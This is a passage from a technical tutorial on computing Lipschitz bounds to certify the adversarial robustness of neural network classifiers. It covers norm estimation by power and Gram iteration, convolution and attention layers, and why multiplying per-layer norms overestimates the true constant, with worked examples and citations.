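When an attacker's budget is in ℓ∞ and the rest of the certificate uses ℓ2, the relevant norm for the first linear stage is the mixed norm ‖A‖∞→₂. This is the largest Euclidean length of Av when no entry of v exceeds 1 in absolute value. The maximum is always reached at a corner of the cube, where every entry is 1 or −1. For A, the corner (1, 1) gives an output of length 4 and (1, −1) gives length 2, so the mixed norm is 4. But the number of corners doubles with each added input dimension, so checking them all for an MNIST digit would mean checking 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

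Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, avoid this search with two upper bounds. For a matrix W with D columns w₁ to w_D,

‖W‖∞→₂ ≤ ‖w₁‖₂ + … + ‖w_D‖₂ and ‖W‖∞→₂ ≤ √D ‖W‖₂.

The length of the longest column is a lower bound on the mixed norm, and the sum of the column lengths is an upper bound. Both columns of A have length √5, so its mixed norm lies between 2.24 and 4.47. The second formula gives √2 × √8 = 4, which is the exact value. For diag(10, 1), the sum of the column lengths gives a better upper bound than the second formula, 11 instead of 14.1, and the exact value is 10.05.

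Steunou and colleagues use these bounds to argue for sparse PCA, in which each direction depends on only a few pixels. Ordinary PCA on 784 pixels has spectral norm 1, so the second bound is √784 = 28. If the sparse directions together use only 196 pixels, the other columns of W are zero and the bound becomes √196 = 14 times the spectral norm. Sparsity can therefore improve an ℓ∞ certificate. They also claim a benefit for ℓ2, but their definition gives every row of W length 1, so the spectral norm cannot fall below 1, its value for ordinary PCA. In their experiments, small networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack behind sparse PCA than behind ordinary PCA, but these experiments do not test the certificates.

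The factor √D is the cost of converting an ℓ∞ budget to ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

To cover the whole ℓ∞ budget, an ℓ2 certificate has to reach this radius, which is about 12 times the common ℓ2 test radius of 36/255.

Converting an ℓ∞ change to ℓ2 and then using the spectral norm can give a far looser bound than computing the mixed norm directly. If a row of 3,072 weights has a single non-zero entry of 1, an ℓ∞ change of size ε moves the output by at most ε, but the conversion gives a bound of about 55ε.

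### Power iteration

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm without computing all singular values:

1. Draw a random vector u and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Au. Its length is the current estimate of the norm.
3. Compute Aᵀ(Au), scale it to length 1, and use it as the new u in step 2.

Each round multiplies the component of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. For A these squares are 8 and 2, so the component along the second direction shrinks fourfold relative to the component along the top direction in every round. The estimates converge to the spectral norm as long as the starting vector has a nonzero component along the top direction.

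Power iteration estimates approach the spectral norm from below, because each is the factor by which A lengthens one vector, while the spectral norm is the largest such factor over all vectors. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration gives 2.236 for A, then 2.765, 2.824 and 2.828. A certificate that used the first value would give a radius 26% too large. Errors also multiply across layers, so if each of ten norms is 2% too low, the radius is 22% too large.

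Stopping early can be much worse for large matrices. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1. A random starting vector typically has only a thousandth of its squared length along the top direction, so the first estimate is about √(0.1 + 1) ≈ 1.05, nearly ten times too low. The second is about 9.5. Later estimates may be accurate enough for most purposes, but an estimate even slightly too low is not a sound bound.

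The vector u can also get stuck during training, when software usually runs one round per weight update and reuses the old u. Tsuzuku and colleagues observed this with batch normalisation, which multiplies its input by a diagonal matrix. If the matrix is diag(3, 1), u converges to (1, 0). If training then changes the matrix to diag(3, 5), u does not move and the estimate stays at 3. They therefore add a small perturbation to u in every round.

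For certification, Tsuzuku and colleagues give an error bound that holds with a stated probability. Let R_k be the length of AᵀAu in round k, before rescaling, and let Δ be the change in R from the previous round multiplied by the number of inputs. The square of the spectral norm then exceeds R_k by less than

(Δ + √(Δ(4R_k + Δ))) / 2

with a probability of more than 1 − √(2/π), which is only about 20%. Repeating the calculation from 128 random starts and taking the largest bound reduces the chance of failure to less than 10⁻¹². Because Δ includes the number of inputs, the bound becomes useful only once the estimates have almost stopped changing.

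### Sound upper bounds

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, propose a method that approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces A with AᵀA, which squares every singular value, and repeats this step on the result. After t steps, the Frobenius norm of the current matrix, raised to the power 1/2ᵗ, is a bound on the spectral norm of A. For A itself, one step gives

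(8² + 2²)^(1/4) ≈ 2.872.

The smaller singular value's contribution can only increase the result, so the bound is sound at every step. Repeated squaring quickly makes that contribution negligible.

| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2361 | 3.1623 |
| 1 | 2.7653 | 2.8716 |
| 2 | 2.8243 | 2.8298 |
| 3 | 2.8282 | 2.8284 |

In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration matched the reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, whereas power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation, however, because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix by a vector. The entries also grow quickly, and after ten steps those for A would be around 10⁴⁶², too large for 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Implementations therefore rescale the matrix at each step and undo the rescaling at the end so that the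 result is still a bound.

Row sums give a quicker sound bound. The square of the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, and no eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds its largest absolute row sum. For A, the rows of AᵀA are (5, 3) and (3, 5), so the bound is √8, which is exact. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the bound is 1.73, while the true norm is 1.62. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends Gram iteration from the Frobenius norm to other matrix norms, and one step with the ℓ∞ norm gives the row-sum bound.

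Row-sum rescaling uses the same sums to change the matrix rather than bound its norm. Brau and colleagues list it as AOL, a type of layer for training 1-Lipschitz networks. It divides column j of A by the square root of the j-th absolute row sum of AᵀA. If D is the diagonal matrix of these row sums, then vᵀAᵀAv ≤ vᵀDv for every vector v, so the rescaled matrix has spectral norm at most 1. Both row sums are 8 here, so the method divides all of A by √8.

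Incorrect code can produce an invalid Lipschitz bound even when the formula is sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a certifier by Leino and colleagues that relies on an unsound estimate of the Lipschitz constant, and identifies a separate programming error in it. The three researchers trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes cancel in the product bound, but the certifier computed tiny constants and reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. The programming error caused this failure, not power iteration. For extremely small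 weights, rounding alone led the same software to compute a Lipschitz constant of 0.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. The certifier computes the norms by Gram iteration with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors in the certification code. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) adapts the method to 64-bit floating-point numbers. The adapted version bounds the rounding error of each matrix product, allows for it in the result, and rounds square roots up, so the final value is still an upper bound on the norm.

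### Convolutions

A convolution is a linear map on whole images. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 32 × 32 images, its full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns. But the 3 × 3 kernel has only 36,864 weights, which fit into a 64 × 576 matrix with one row per output channel. The spectral norm of this reshaped kernel is quick to compute, but it only measures how much the kernel can stretch the contents of one window.

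Tsuzuku and colleagues relate this norm to that of the full map. If W′ is the reshaped kernel and no pixel lies in more than n windows, then

‖W′‖₂ ≤ ‖convolution‖₂ ≤ √n ‖W′‖₂.

The left inequality makes the reshaped kernel's norm a lower bound on the true norm, so it cannot certify a Lipschitz bound by itself. With 3 × 3 windows centred on every pixel, n is 9 and the true norm can be up to three times larger. Over ten layers, the product of these lower bounds could be too small by a factor of up to 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000. An early method for normalising layers used the reshaped kernel's norm, which Delattre and colleagues call a "loose proxy".

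Multiplying by √n, where n is the maximum number of windows that contain any one pixel, restores soundness. With 4 × 4 windows placed two pixels apart, a pixel lies in at most four windows, so the factor is 2. Using the window size alone would give n = 16 and a factor of 4.

*Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* uses the average number of windows per pixel instead of the maximum, because pixels near a zero-padded border lie in fewer windows. For 3 × 3 windows on a 32 × 32 image, this lowers the factor from 3 to 2.94. The paper acknowledges that the result is not a strict upper bound. For example, a kernel with all nine weights equal to 1 has a reshaped norm of 3, so the estimate is 8.81, but the true norm is 8.95. An image that is brightest in the centre reaches the true norm because most of its energy is in pixels that lie in nine windows.

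With circular padding, where the image wraps around at its borders, a Fourier calculation gives the exact norm of a convolution. A single-channel convolution multiplies each wave that fits a whole number of times into the image by a complex number. These waves form an orthogonal basis, so the operator norm is the largest absolute value among these numbers.

The difference y_t = x_t − x_{t−1} on a circle of four values multiplies a wave of frequency ω by 1 − e^(−iω). The four possible frequencies are 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, and the corresponding factors have absolute values 0, √2, 2 and √2. The norm is the largest of these, 2. The input (1, −1, 1, −1) attains it, since the output is (2, −2, 2, −2). The reshaped kernel (1, −1) has a norm of only √2.

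When a convolution has several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a number, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The norm of the convolution is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. In the example with 64 channels, the calculation needs 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 instead of one with 65,536 rows. Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on all the small matrices in parallel, which gives a sound bound for the whole layer.

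Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, train a layer's Fourier coefficients directly, so finding the layer's exact norm from them takes almost no computation. Some of their certificates apply to features from a frozen network, so those radii are distances between features, not between images. Margaryan and Hamelryck describe their certificates as diagnostics, not robustness guarantees.

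Most convolutional layers pad the image with constant values, usually zeros, instead of wrapping it around. The waves then no longer keep their shape as they pass through the layer, so the Fourier result for the same image size can be too low. For the difference filter on three values, the norm is √3 ≈ 1.73 with wrapping but about 1.80 with zero padding.

The Fourier calculation gives a valid upper bound if the circular grid is k − 1 pixels wider and taller than the image. Filling the extra space with zeros, applying the convolution and cropping the result reproduces the zero-padded convolution, because windows that wrap around contain only zeros beyond the border. Adding zeros preserves length and cropping cannot increase it, so the norm of the zero-padded convolution is at most the circular norm on the larger grid. For three values and a kernel of width 2, the larger grid has four values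 and the bound is 2.

Another bound, which does not depend on the image size, is k times the smallest spectral norm among four matrix reshapings of the kernel. Delattre and colleagues report that a bound of this type also holds for zero padding. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) improves the bound by using the norm of the kernel as a tensor (an array with more than two dimensions), which is at most the spectral norm of any of its reshapings. If software computes the four spectral norms by power iteration, the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

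### Batch normalisation, pooling and residual connections

Adjacent linear stages should be multiplied together before computing a norm. Suppose batch normalisation with frozen statistics follows the matrix A and scales its two outputs by 0.5 and 2. Multiplying the separate norms gives a bound of 2 × 2.83 = 5.66. The combined matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−2, 2), and its spectral norm is 2.83, because batch normalisation shrinks the output that A stretches most. If a ReLU separates the two stages, they cannot be combined. Batch normalisation after a ReLU can be merged with the next weight matrix if no other activation comes between them.

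The same step works for linear input transforms. Steunou and colleagues consider a projection W followed by a linear classifier with weights u, which combine into a single row of weights, Wᵀu. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the exact ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁.

The cost of overlapping pooling windows depends on the norm. For the earlier example of 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, the constants are:

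| Pooling | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4/9 | at most 2/3 | 1 |

Overlap costs nothing in ℓ∞, because neither the maximum nor the average of a window can change by more than its most-changed pixel.

A residual block x + h(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L_h, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the branch h. This bound ignores whether h reinforces the input or cancels part of it. It is 1.5 for both h(x) = x/2 and h(x) = −x/2, which is exact in the first case, where the block computes 1.5x, but three times too large in the second, where it computes x/2. If the branch is linear with matrix B, the norm of I + B, where I is the identity matrix, accounts for this cancellation. When a block changes the number of channels, its shortcut usually has its own weight matrix S, and the bound becomes ‖S‖ + L_h.

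### Dot-product attention

Self-attention works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, which may represent words or image patches. It multiplies the tokens by a weight matrix, then replaces each one with a weighted average of all the results. The averaging weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens, so they change with the input, and the norm of a fixed matrix does not account for their effect.

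*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that there is no global constant by examining a token equal to zero. In the simplest case, the tokens are numbers x₁ to x_N, and the first output is an average in which token j has a weight proportional to exp(a·x₁·x_j). If x₁ = 0, every token has weight 1/N. Raising x₁ slightly shifts weight towards the tokens with larger values (for a > 0), and the derivative of the first output with respect to x₁ is

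1/N + a · Var(x₁, …, x_N),

where Var is the variance of the tokens. With a = 1 and the tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative is 1/3 + 2s²/3. It equals 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, the derivative has no upper limit.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if every token stays inside a ball of known radius r. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this restriction minor because real inputs come from a finite set. But a certificate also depends on how large the constant is. In the example with numbers, the variance can be as large as r², so doubling the radius can almost quadruple the constant. Layer normalisation before attention would keep the tokens inside a ball, but for tokens with 768 features, the radius before any learned scaling is √768 ≈ 28, so r² is 768. The radius must also hold for every perturbed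 input, not just the original image.

Some attention designs replace the dot product. Brau and colleagues describe one that computes the attention weights from negative squared distances between tokens. It has a finite global Lipschitz constant, but the known bound worsens with sequence length. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

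## Why the product overestimates the true constant

In the worked example, the product bound was 8.49, but neither of the two perturbations moved the score by more than 1.5 times its own length. The true constant is the most that the whole system can stretch a small change to an input. The product is how much the system would stretch that change if every stage stretched it by that stage's maximum.

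The chain rule shows where the excess comes from. At a raw input x where every stage is differentiable, the Jacobian of the whole system is

W_k · D_{k−1} · W_{k−1} ⋯ D₁ · W₁ · J_T(x),

where J_T(x) is the Jacobian of the transform and each D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes at that input. The true constant is the largest norm of this matrix over all inputs or, for a ReLU network, over all activation patterns, as *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) states. Only patterns that some input produces count. The product bound multiplies the largest possible norms of the separate factors, even if no single input combines them.

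### Directions that do not line up

The example's transform T(x) = (tanh(2x₁), x₂/2) stretches the first coordinate by a factor of up to 2 and halves the second. The matrix W₁ = diag(0.5, 3) halves the first coordinate and triples the second. The product multiplies 2 by 3, although no coordinate receives both factors.

Bounding W₁∘T as one stage removes this error. The combined stage computes (0.5 tanh(2x₁), 1.5x₂). The first entry changes at most as fast as x₁, and the second changes 1.5 times as fast as x₂, so the stage's constant is 1.5 instead of 6. The constant of W₂ = (1, 1) is √2, so the bound for the system falls to 1.5√2 ≈ 2.12.

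This bound is still too high because W₂ stretches most along the diagonal (1, 1), whereas the combined stage reaches a stretch factor of 1.5 only along the second coordinate. The score is ReLU(0.5 tanh(2x₁)) + ReLU(1.5x₂). Its gradient approaches (1, 1.5) when x₂ is positive and x₁ approaches 0 from above, and neither entry ever exceeds these values. The true constant is therefore √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.80.

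| Constant used | Value | Looseness | Certified radius for a score gap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all stages | 8.49 | 4.7 | 0.106 |
| W₁∘T bounded as one stage | 2.12 | 1.2 | 0.424 |
| True constant | 1.80 | 1 | 0.499 |

Even the true constant does not give the exact distance to the decision threshold. At the input (0, 1), lowering x₁ has no effect because the first ReLU already outputs zero. The score can fall from 1.5 to 0.6 only if x₂ falls from 1 to 0.4, so the distance is 0.6. The global constant accounts for the steeper slope where x₁ is positive, which does not help an attacker here.

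With many layers, misalignment alone can make the product useless. If a network has k wide square layers without activations, and its weights are independent Gaussians scaled so that each layer has norm 2, the product of the norms is 2^k. By random-matrix theory, the norm of the multiplied matrices approaches √((k + 1)^(k+1) / k^k) as the width grows.

| Layers | Product of the norms | Norm of the multiplied matrices | Looseness |
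|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 16.5 | 8 × 10²⁸ |

Each layer doubles the length of changes in only a few directions, and the layers before it rarely turn a change toward one of those directions. Training changes the weights, so these figures do not predict how loose the bound is for a trained network.

### Worst cases that never coincide

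A transform can be steepest where the network's output is constant. For example, √(x + 0.01) has its largest slope, 5, at black pixels. If the next unit computes ReLU(z − 0.5) from the transformed pixel z, it is active only for pixels brighter than 0.24, where the slope of the transform is below 1. The true constant of the two stages together is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 5. If the transform is log(x + 0.01) and the unit switches on at the same brightness, the true constant is 4 and the product is 100.

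The network may also be most sensitive to changes that the transform cannot produce. Suppose T copies a grey image into the three channels of a colour image, and the first layer has two units for each pixel. One detects colour contrast with the weights (2, −1, −1), and the other averages the channels with the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Copying has constant √3 and the layer has spectral norm √6, so the product is √18 ≈ 4.24. But the three channels of a grey image are always equal, so the contrast unit outputs zero, the averaging unit returns the grey value, and the true constant is 1.

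Zou and colleagues note that this effect can loosen the bound between any two layers, since the signal that a layer amplifies most may lie outside the range of the layer before it. In the grey-image example, multiplying the two matrices before computing the norm removes the error, but this does not work if the restriction comes from a nonlinear function. For example, a transform that ends in tanh never outputs more than 1, so a unit that then computes ReLU(100(z − 1)) always outputs 0, but it still contributes a factor of 100 to the product.

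### Units that are never active

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, attribute the looseness of the product to three causes: inactive units, biases and badly scaled weights. Their example of an inactive unit is

z = ReLU(−1000y), with y = ReLU(1000x).

Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, −1000y is never positive, so z is 0 for every x. The network's true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product of its layers' constants is 1000 × 1000, or one million. Smaller weights would reduce this bound without making it exact. For example, the product for ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is 1, but the true constant is still 0.

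Kuang and colleagues also discuss a unit ReLU(1000h) whose input h is negative for the whole training set. This case is different because an unusual input may still activate the unit, and the unit's true global constant is 1,000. A global bound must therefore include this factor, although a local bound around a normal input could omit it. Computing the exact range of values that a unit can receive is intractable in general.

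### Biases

Although the product does not depend on the biases, Kuang and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that it is exact for a single layer, meaning one square weight matrix combined with a bias and an activation. The bias and activation can both come after the matrix, both come before it, or be split, with the activation before the matrix and the bias after. If both come after, the matrix must be generic, for example invertible. The proof uses an input that puts every unit at the steepest point of its activation. The Jacobian there is the weight matrix times the steepest slope, so its norm equals the product.

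Adding a second weight matrix can make the product arbitrarily loose. Theorem 3.4 uses networks with one input, d hidden units and one output. For ReLU, the network is

f(x) = −ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 3) + …

With d = 100, both weight matrices have 100 entries of size 1 and therefore norm 10, so the product is 100. As x increases, the units switch on one after another, and each new unit cancels the slope of the one before. The slope is always 0 or 1, so the true constant is 1. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1 instead, only the 50 units with negative output weights are active for x between −1 and 1, so the slope there is −50.

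The other constructions work similarly. Every network in the table has 100 hidden units and a product bound of 100. The output weights alternate in sign for ReLU and all equal 1 for tanh and sine.

| Activation | Biases | True constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 2, 3, … | 1 |
| ReLU | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 50 |
| tanh | all 0 | 100 |
| tanh | 1, 2, 3, … | about 2 |
| sine | all 0 | 100 |
| sine | π, 2π, 3π, … | 0 |

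In the second tanh network, the steep parts of the curves lie at different inputs and hardly overlap. In the last network, neighbouring sine waves cancel exactly (Theorem 3.5).

A bound that uses only the weights has to hold for the worst possible biases. Kuang and colleagues conclude that even methods that need more computation, if they ignore biases, can give bounds that are too large by a factor proportional to the width for every ReLU or tanh layer, and by an unlimited factor for sine layers. Their constructions prove that such networks exist, but not that training produces them.

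In the ReLU example, biases explain only part of the gap, since even the worst biases give 50, not 100. The other factor of 2 arises because the product uses only the activation's maximum steepness. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, point out that such a bound would be the same if the activation could also slope downwards just as steeply. The absolute value does, and replacing ReLU with it in the network with alternating biases gives a slope of −100 between −1 and 1. ReLU never decreases, so its slopes cannot add up in this way.

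### Badly scaled weights

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dividing a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive λ and multiplying its outgoing weights by λ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. But it changes the product of the norms if the other units in the layer keep their old weights.

In the worked example, the network after the transform has W₁ = diag(0.5, 3) and W₂ = (1, 1). Rescaling its first hidden unit gives W₁ = diag(0.5/λ, 3) and W₂ = (λ, 1). The network's true constant is √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04 for every λ.

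| λ | ‖W₁‖ | ‖W₂‖ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 3 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 3 | 10.05 | 30.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 100.0 | 300 |

With λ = 1/6, both hidden units receive weights of the same size, and the product is exact. As λ grows, the product becomes arbitrarily loose. Theorem 3.7 uses this idea to show that every ReLU network with at least two units in some layer has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large product bound. The condition is necessary because the two changes cancel in a layer with only one unit.

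Rescaling can also make the bound for the complete system exact. When W₁∘T is treated as one stage, its entries have constants 1 and 1.5. Dividing the second entry by 1.5 and changing W₂ to (1, 1.5) leaves the score unchanged. The combined stage then has constant 1 and W₂ has norm 1.80, so their product equals the true constant.

The condition number of a matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one, measures how unevenly it stretches different directions. Theorem 3.8 concerns networks without activations whose square weight matrices multiply to the identity, so the true constant is 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that K, the product of the matrices' norms, reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1. For example, diag(10, 1) followed by diag(0.1, 1) gives the identity, but K is 10 because the first matrix has norm 10 and the second has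 norm 1.

The main step of the proof shows that K is at least the condition number κ of each layer. For the last layer W_L, the other layers multiply to its inverse, so

K ≥ ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁‖ = ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_L⁻¹‖ = κ(W_L).

A square matrix with condition number 1 is a scalar multiple of an orthogonal matrix, so it stretches every direction equally and misalignment cannot occur. The theorem does not cover activations, but Kuang and colleagues argue that the principle still applies, and they report that penalising the product during training nearly eliminates the overestimate.

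### When the product is exact

The product is exact if some input puts every stage at its steepest point and every stage stretches some change to that input by its maximum factor. It is also exact if inputs come arbitrarily close to meeting these conditions. A chain of orthogonal matrices without activations meets them for every input and direction. The product is also exact for scattering networks, since Zou and colleagues describe their bound of 1 as tight.

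For a network with one hidden layer, the condition number κ(W) of the first weight matrix W can limit how much the product overestimates the true constant. Kuang and colleagues prove that for A|Wx|, where W is invertible and the absolute value applies entry by entry, the product is at most κ(W) times the true constant. For A cos(Wx) + B sin(Wx), the limit is √2 κ(W) times the true constant.

The product also overestimates the Lipschitz constant of A ReLU(Wx + b) by at most a factor of κ(W), whatever the biases, if the rows of W are linearly independent. Under this condition, Wx + b can take any value, so some input activates every unit, and the Jacobian there is AW. The hidden-layer direction that A stretches most comes from some input change that W stretches by at least its smallest singular value. The norm of AW, and therefore the Lipschitz constant, is at least ‖A‖ ‖W‖ / κ(W).

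Rows can be independent only if the layer has no more units than inputs. The networks in Theorem 3.4 have one input and many hidden units, which is why their biases can make the product so much larger than the true constant. The argument also concerns the constant over all real inputs. The input that activates every unit may have pixel values outside the permitted range, so the constant on actual images can be smaller. The argument does not extend to a second hidden layer. For example, both weights in ReLU(−ReLU(x)) have condition number 1, but the output is always zero.

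### The √2 in the certified radius

The certificate margin / (√2 L) can be smaller than necessary even if L is the true constant. The factor √2 covers the case in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts, so the certificate is too conservative if the scores change in some other way when they change fastest.

For a linear classifier, the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores is the Euclidean norm of the difference between their weight rows, so how much the product overestimates this constant depends on the weights.

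| Rows for the two classes | √2 × spectral norm | Exact rate for the lead | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (10, 1) and (10, 0) | 20.03 | 1 | 20 |

In the last row, both scores contain the term 10x₁. Adding the same function to every score never changes the prediction, but it can raise L without limit, so the slack can be much larger than √2. Fazlyab and colleagues avoid this slack by bounding a separate constant for each score difference, much as Tsuzuku and colleagues do for the last layer. The looseness of L does not include this slack, which adds to the overestimates measured below. Classifiers with a single score, such as the worked example, do not have this slack.

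### Bounding the looseness from both sides

The true constant of a large network is out of reach, so its looseness has to lie between two computable limits. The norm of the Jacobian at any input where it exists is a lower bound on the true constant, and so is the ratio of output distance to input distance for any pair of inputs. Let U be the product, ℓ a lower bound and U′ a tighter sound upper bound. Then

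U / U′ ≤ looseness ≤ U / ℓ.

The right-hand limit is tighter when the search finds a steeper point. In the worked example, the gradient at (−1, −1) is zero and gives no limit. At (1, 1), the gradient has length 1.50, so the looseness is at most 5.7. At (0.1, 1), the length is 1.78 and the limit is 4.8, close to the true looseness of 4.7.

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports upper and lower bounds on the true constant. For one network, the product is 997.5, a tighter upper bound is 406.7, and the largest measured ratio, which is a lower bound, is 27.9. If the tighter upper bound is sound, the product overestimates the true constant by a factor of about 2.5 to 36. For a second network, the product is 727.1 and the largest measured ratio is 19.3, so the product is at most about 38 times the true constant.

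Comparing pairs of images from a dataset usually gives a weak lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Zou and colleagues passed a million random pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, through the convolutional layers of AlexNet. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 0.0073. They then computed the Jacobian norm at 500 images and found values between 0.2 and 1.6. The product is about 2,510, so the Jacobian norms imply that it overestimates the true constant by a factor of at most 1,600, while the pairs alone would allow a factor of up to 340,000. The pairs give a weaker bound because two photographs are far apart, and the steep slope at an image persists only over very small distances. The choice of images also matters, since Jacobian norms were much smaller at images of pure noise than at photographs.

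Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tested how much sampling gradients only at training points underestimates the Lipschitz constant. They trained a ReLU network on points in a square in the plane, where computing the gradient norm at a million points was feasible. The largest norm was 144.2, compared with 135.8 at the training points alone, while the product bound was 389.1. The training points came close because they lie near the decision boundary, where the function is steepest.

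They repeated the check on ImageNet with ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers. They took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and computed the norm at a million weighted averages of them. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This suggests that the lower bound is good for inputs similar to the data. The network could still be much steeper elsewhere, and a global constant must cover those regions too.

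### Measured gaps

Kuang and colleagues cite plots in two earlier papers as evidence that the product overestimates the true constant by factors from about 10² to over 10²⁰. The larger figure comes from a plot in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019), which shows bounds for an untrained 100-layer network with random Gaussian weights. Like the calculation above, the plot illustrates the effect of depth on random layers, so it is weak evidence about working classifiers.

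The same 2019 paper also uses the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, without the activations, as a lower bound. For a ReLU network, this is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if some input activates every unit at once. For ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)), it gives one million, although the true constant is 0. The paper therefore does not prove its claim that the true constants of its MNIST networks lie very close to this value.

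Measurements on trained networks cover an even wider range than the one Kuang and colleagues cite. The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the looseness, since the true constant may be higher than the lower bound.

| Source | Network and data | Lower bound from | Product | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | small cosine–sine network, Iris | search over pairs | 179.2 | 105.7 | 1.7 |
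| Khromov and Singh | ReLU network, points in a plane | gradients at a million points | 389.1 | 144.2 | 2.7 |
| Kuang and colleagues | larger network, MNIST | search over pairs | 187.3 | 59.0 | 3.2 |
| Zou and colleagues | AlexNet features, ImageNet | Jacobians at 500 images | 2,510 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| Zou and colleagues | GoogleNet features, ImageNet | a million random pairs | 9.7 × 10¹² | 0.048 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
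| Khromov and Singh | ResNet50, ImageNet | Jacobians at sampled images | – | – | about 10⁴⁰ |

Kuang and colleagues trained these networks on MNIST and Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, without penalising the product. They used a numerical optimiser to search for a pair of inputs between which the output changes steeply, starting from training examples and keeping the best of 20 runs. The ratio for any one pair cannot exceed the true constant, so the search gives a lower bound, but the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, as if it were an upper bound.

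Depth is the clearest difference between the networks with small ratios and those with large ones, although they also differ in architecture and in how the researchers searched for a lower bound. A gap of 10⁴⁰ over 50 layers corresponds to a factor of about 6 per layer. For ResNet50, Khromov and Singh found that the product was already about 10²⁷ before training, and attribute this to exponential growth with depth. The GoogleNet figure is harder to interpret because its lower bound comes from pairs of photographs, which for AlexNet gave a value about 200 times smaller than the Jacobians did.

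Zou and colleagues also measured the effect of the ReLUs by replacing them with the identity and comparing random pairs again. The largest ratio rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 for AlexNet and from 0.048 to 1,100 for GoogleNet. Removing the ReLUs doesn't change the product, so on these pairs they account for a factor of about 12 of the gap between the product and the largest ratio in AlexNet, and about 23,000 in GoogleNet. Even without ReLUs, the ratios remain far below the products.

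Training does not necessarily make the product looser. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of MNIST. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound on the true constant grew 63-fold during training and the product grew 66-fold, so the ratio of the product to the lower bound hardly changed. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product only 10-fold, so the ratio fell to about a quarter of its initial value. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both bounds rose with width, peaked at about the same width, and then fell. The product can therefore indicate which of two networks of the same design is more sensitive, even when it is too large to certify a useful radius.

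## Tighter bounds for a network that is already trained

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so only a better calculation can lower its bound. The product bound uses one number per layer. Other methods also use how the weights of neighbouring layers align, the ReLU's slope, which is never negative, or which units can switch near a given input. These methods need more computation, and some run out of memory or time on large networks.

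### SeqLip: alignment between neighbouring layers

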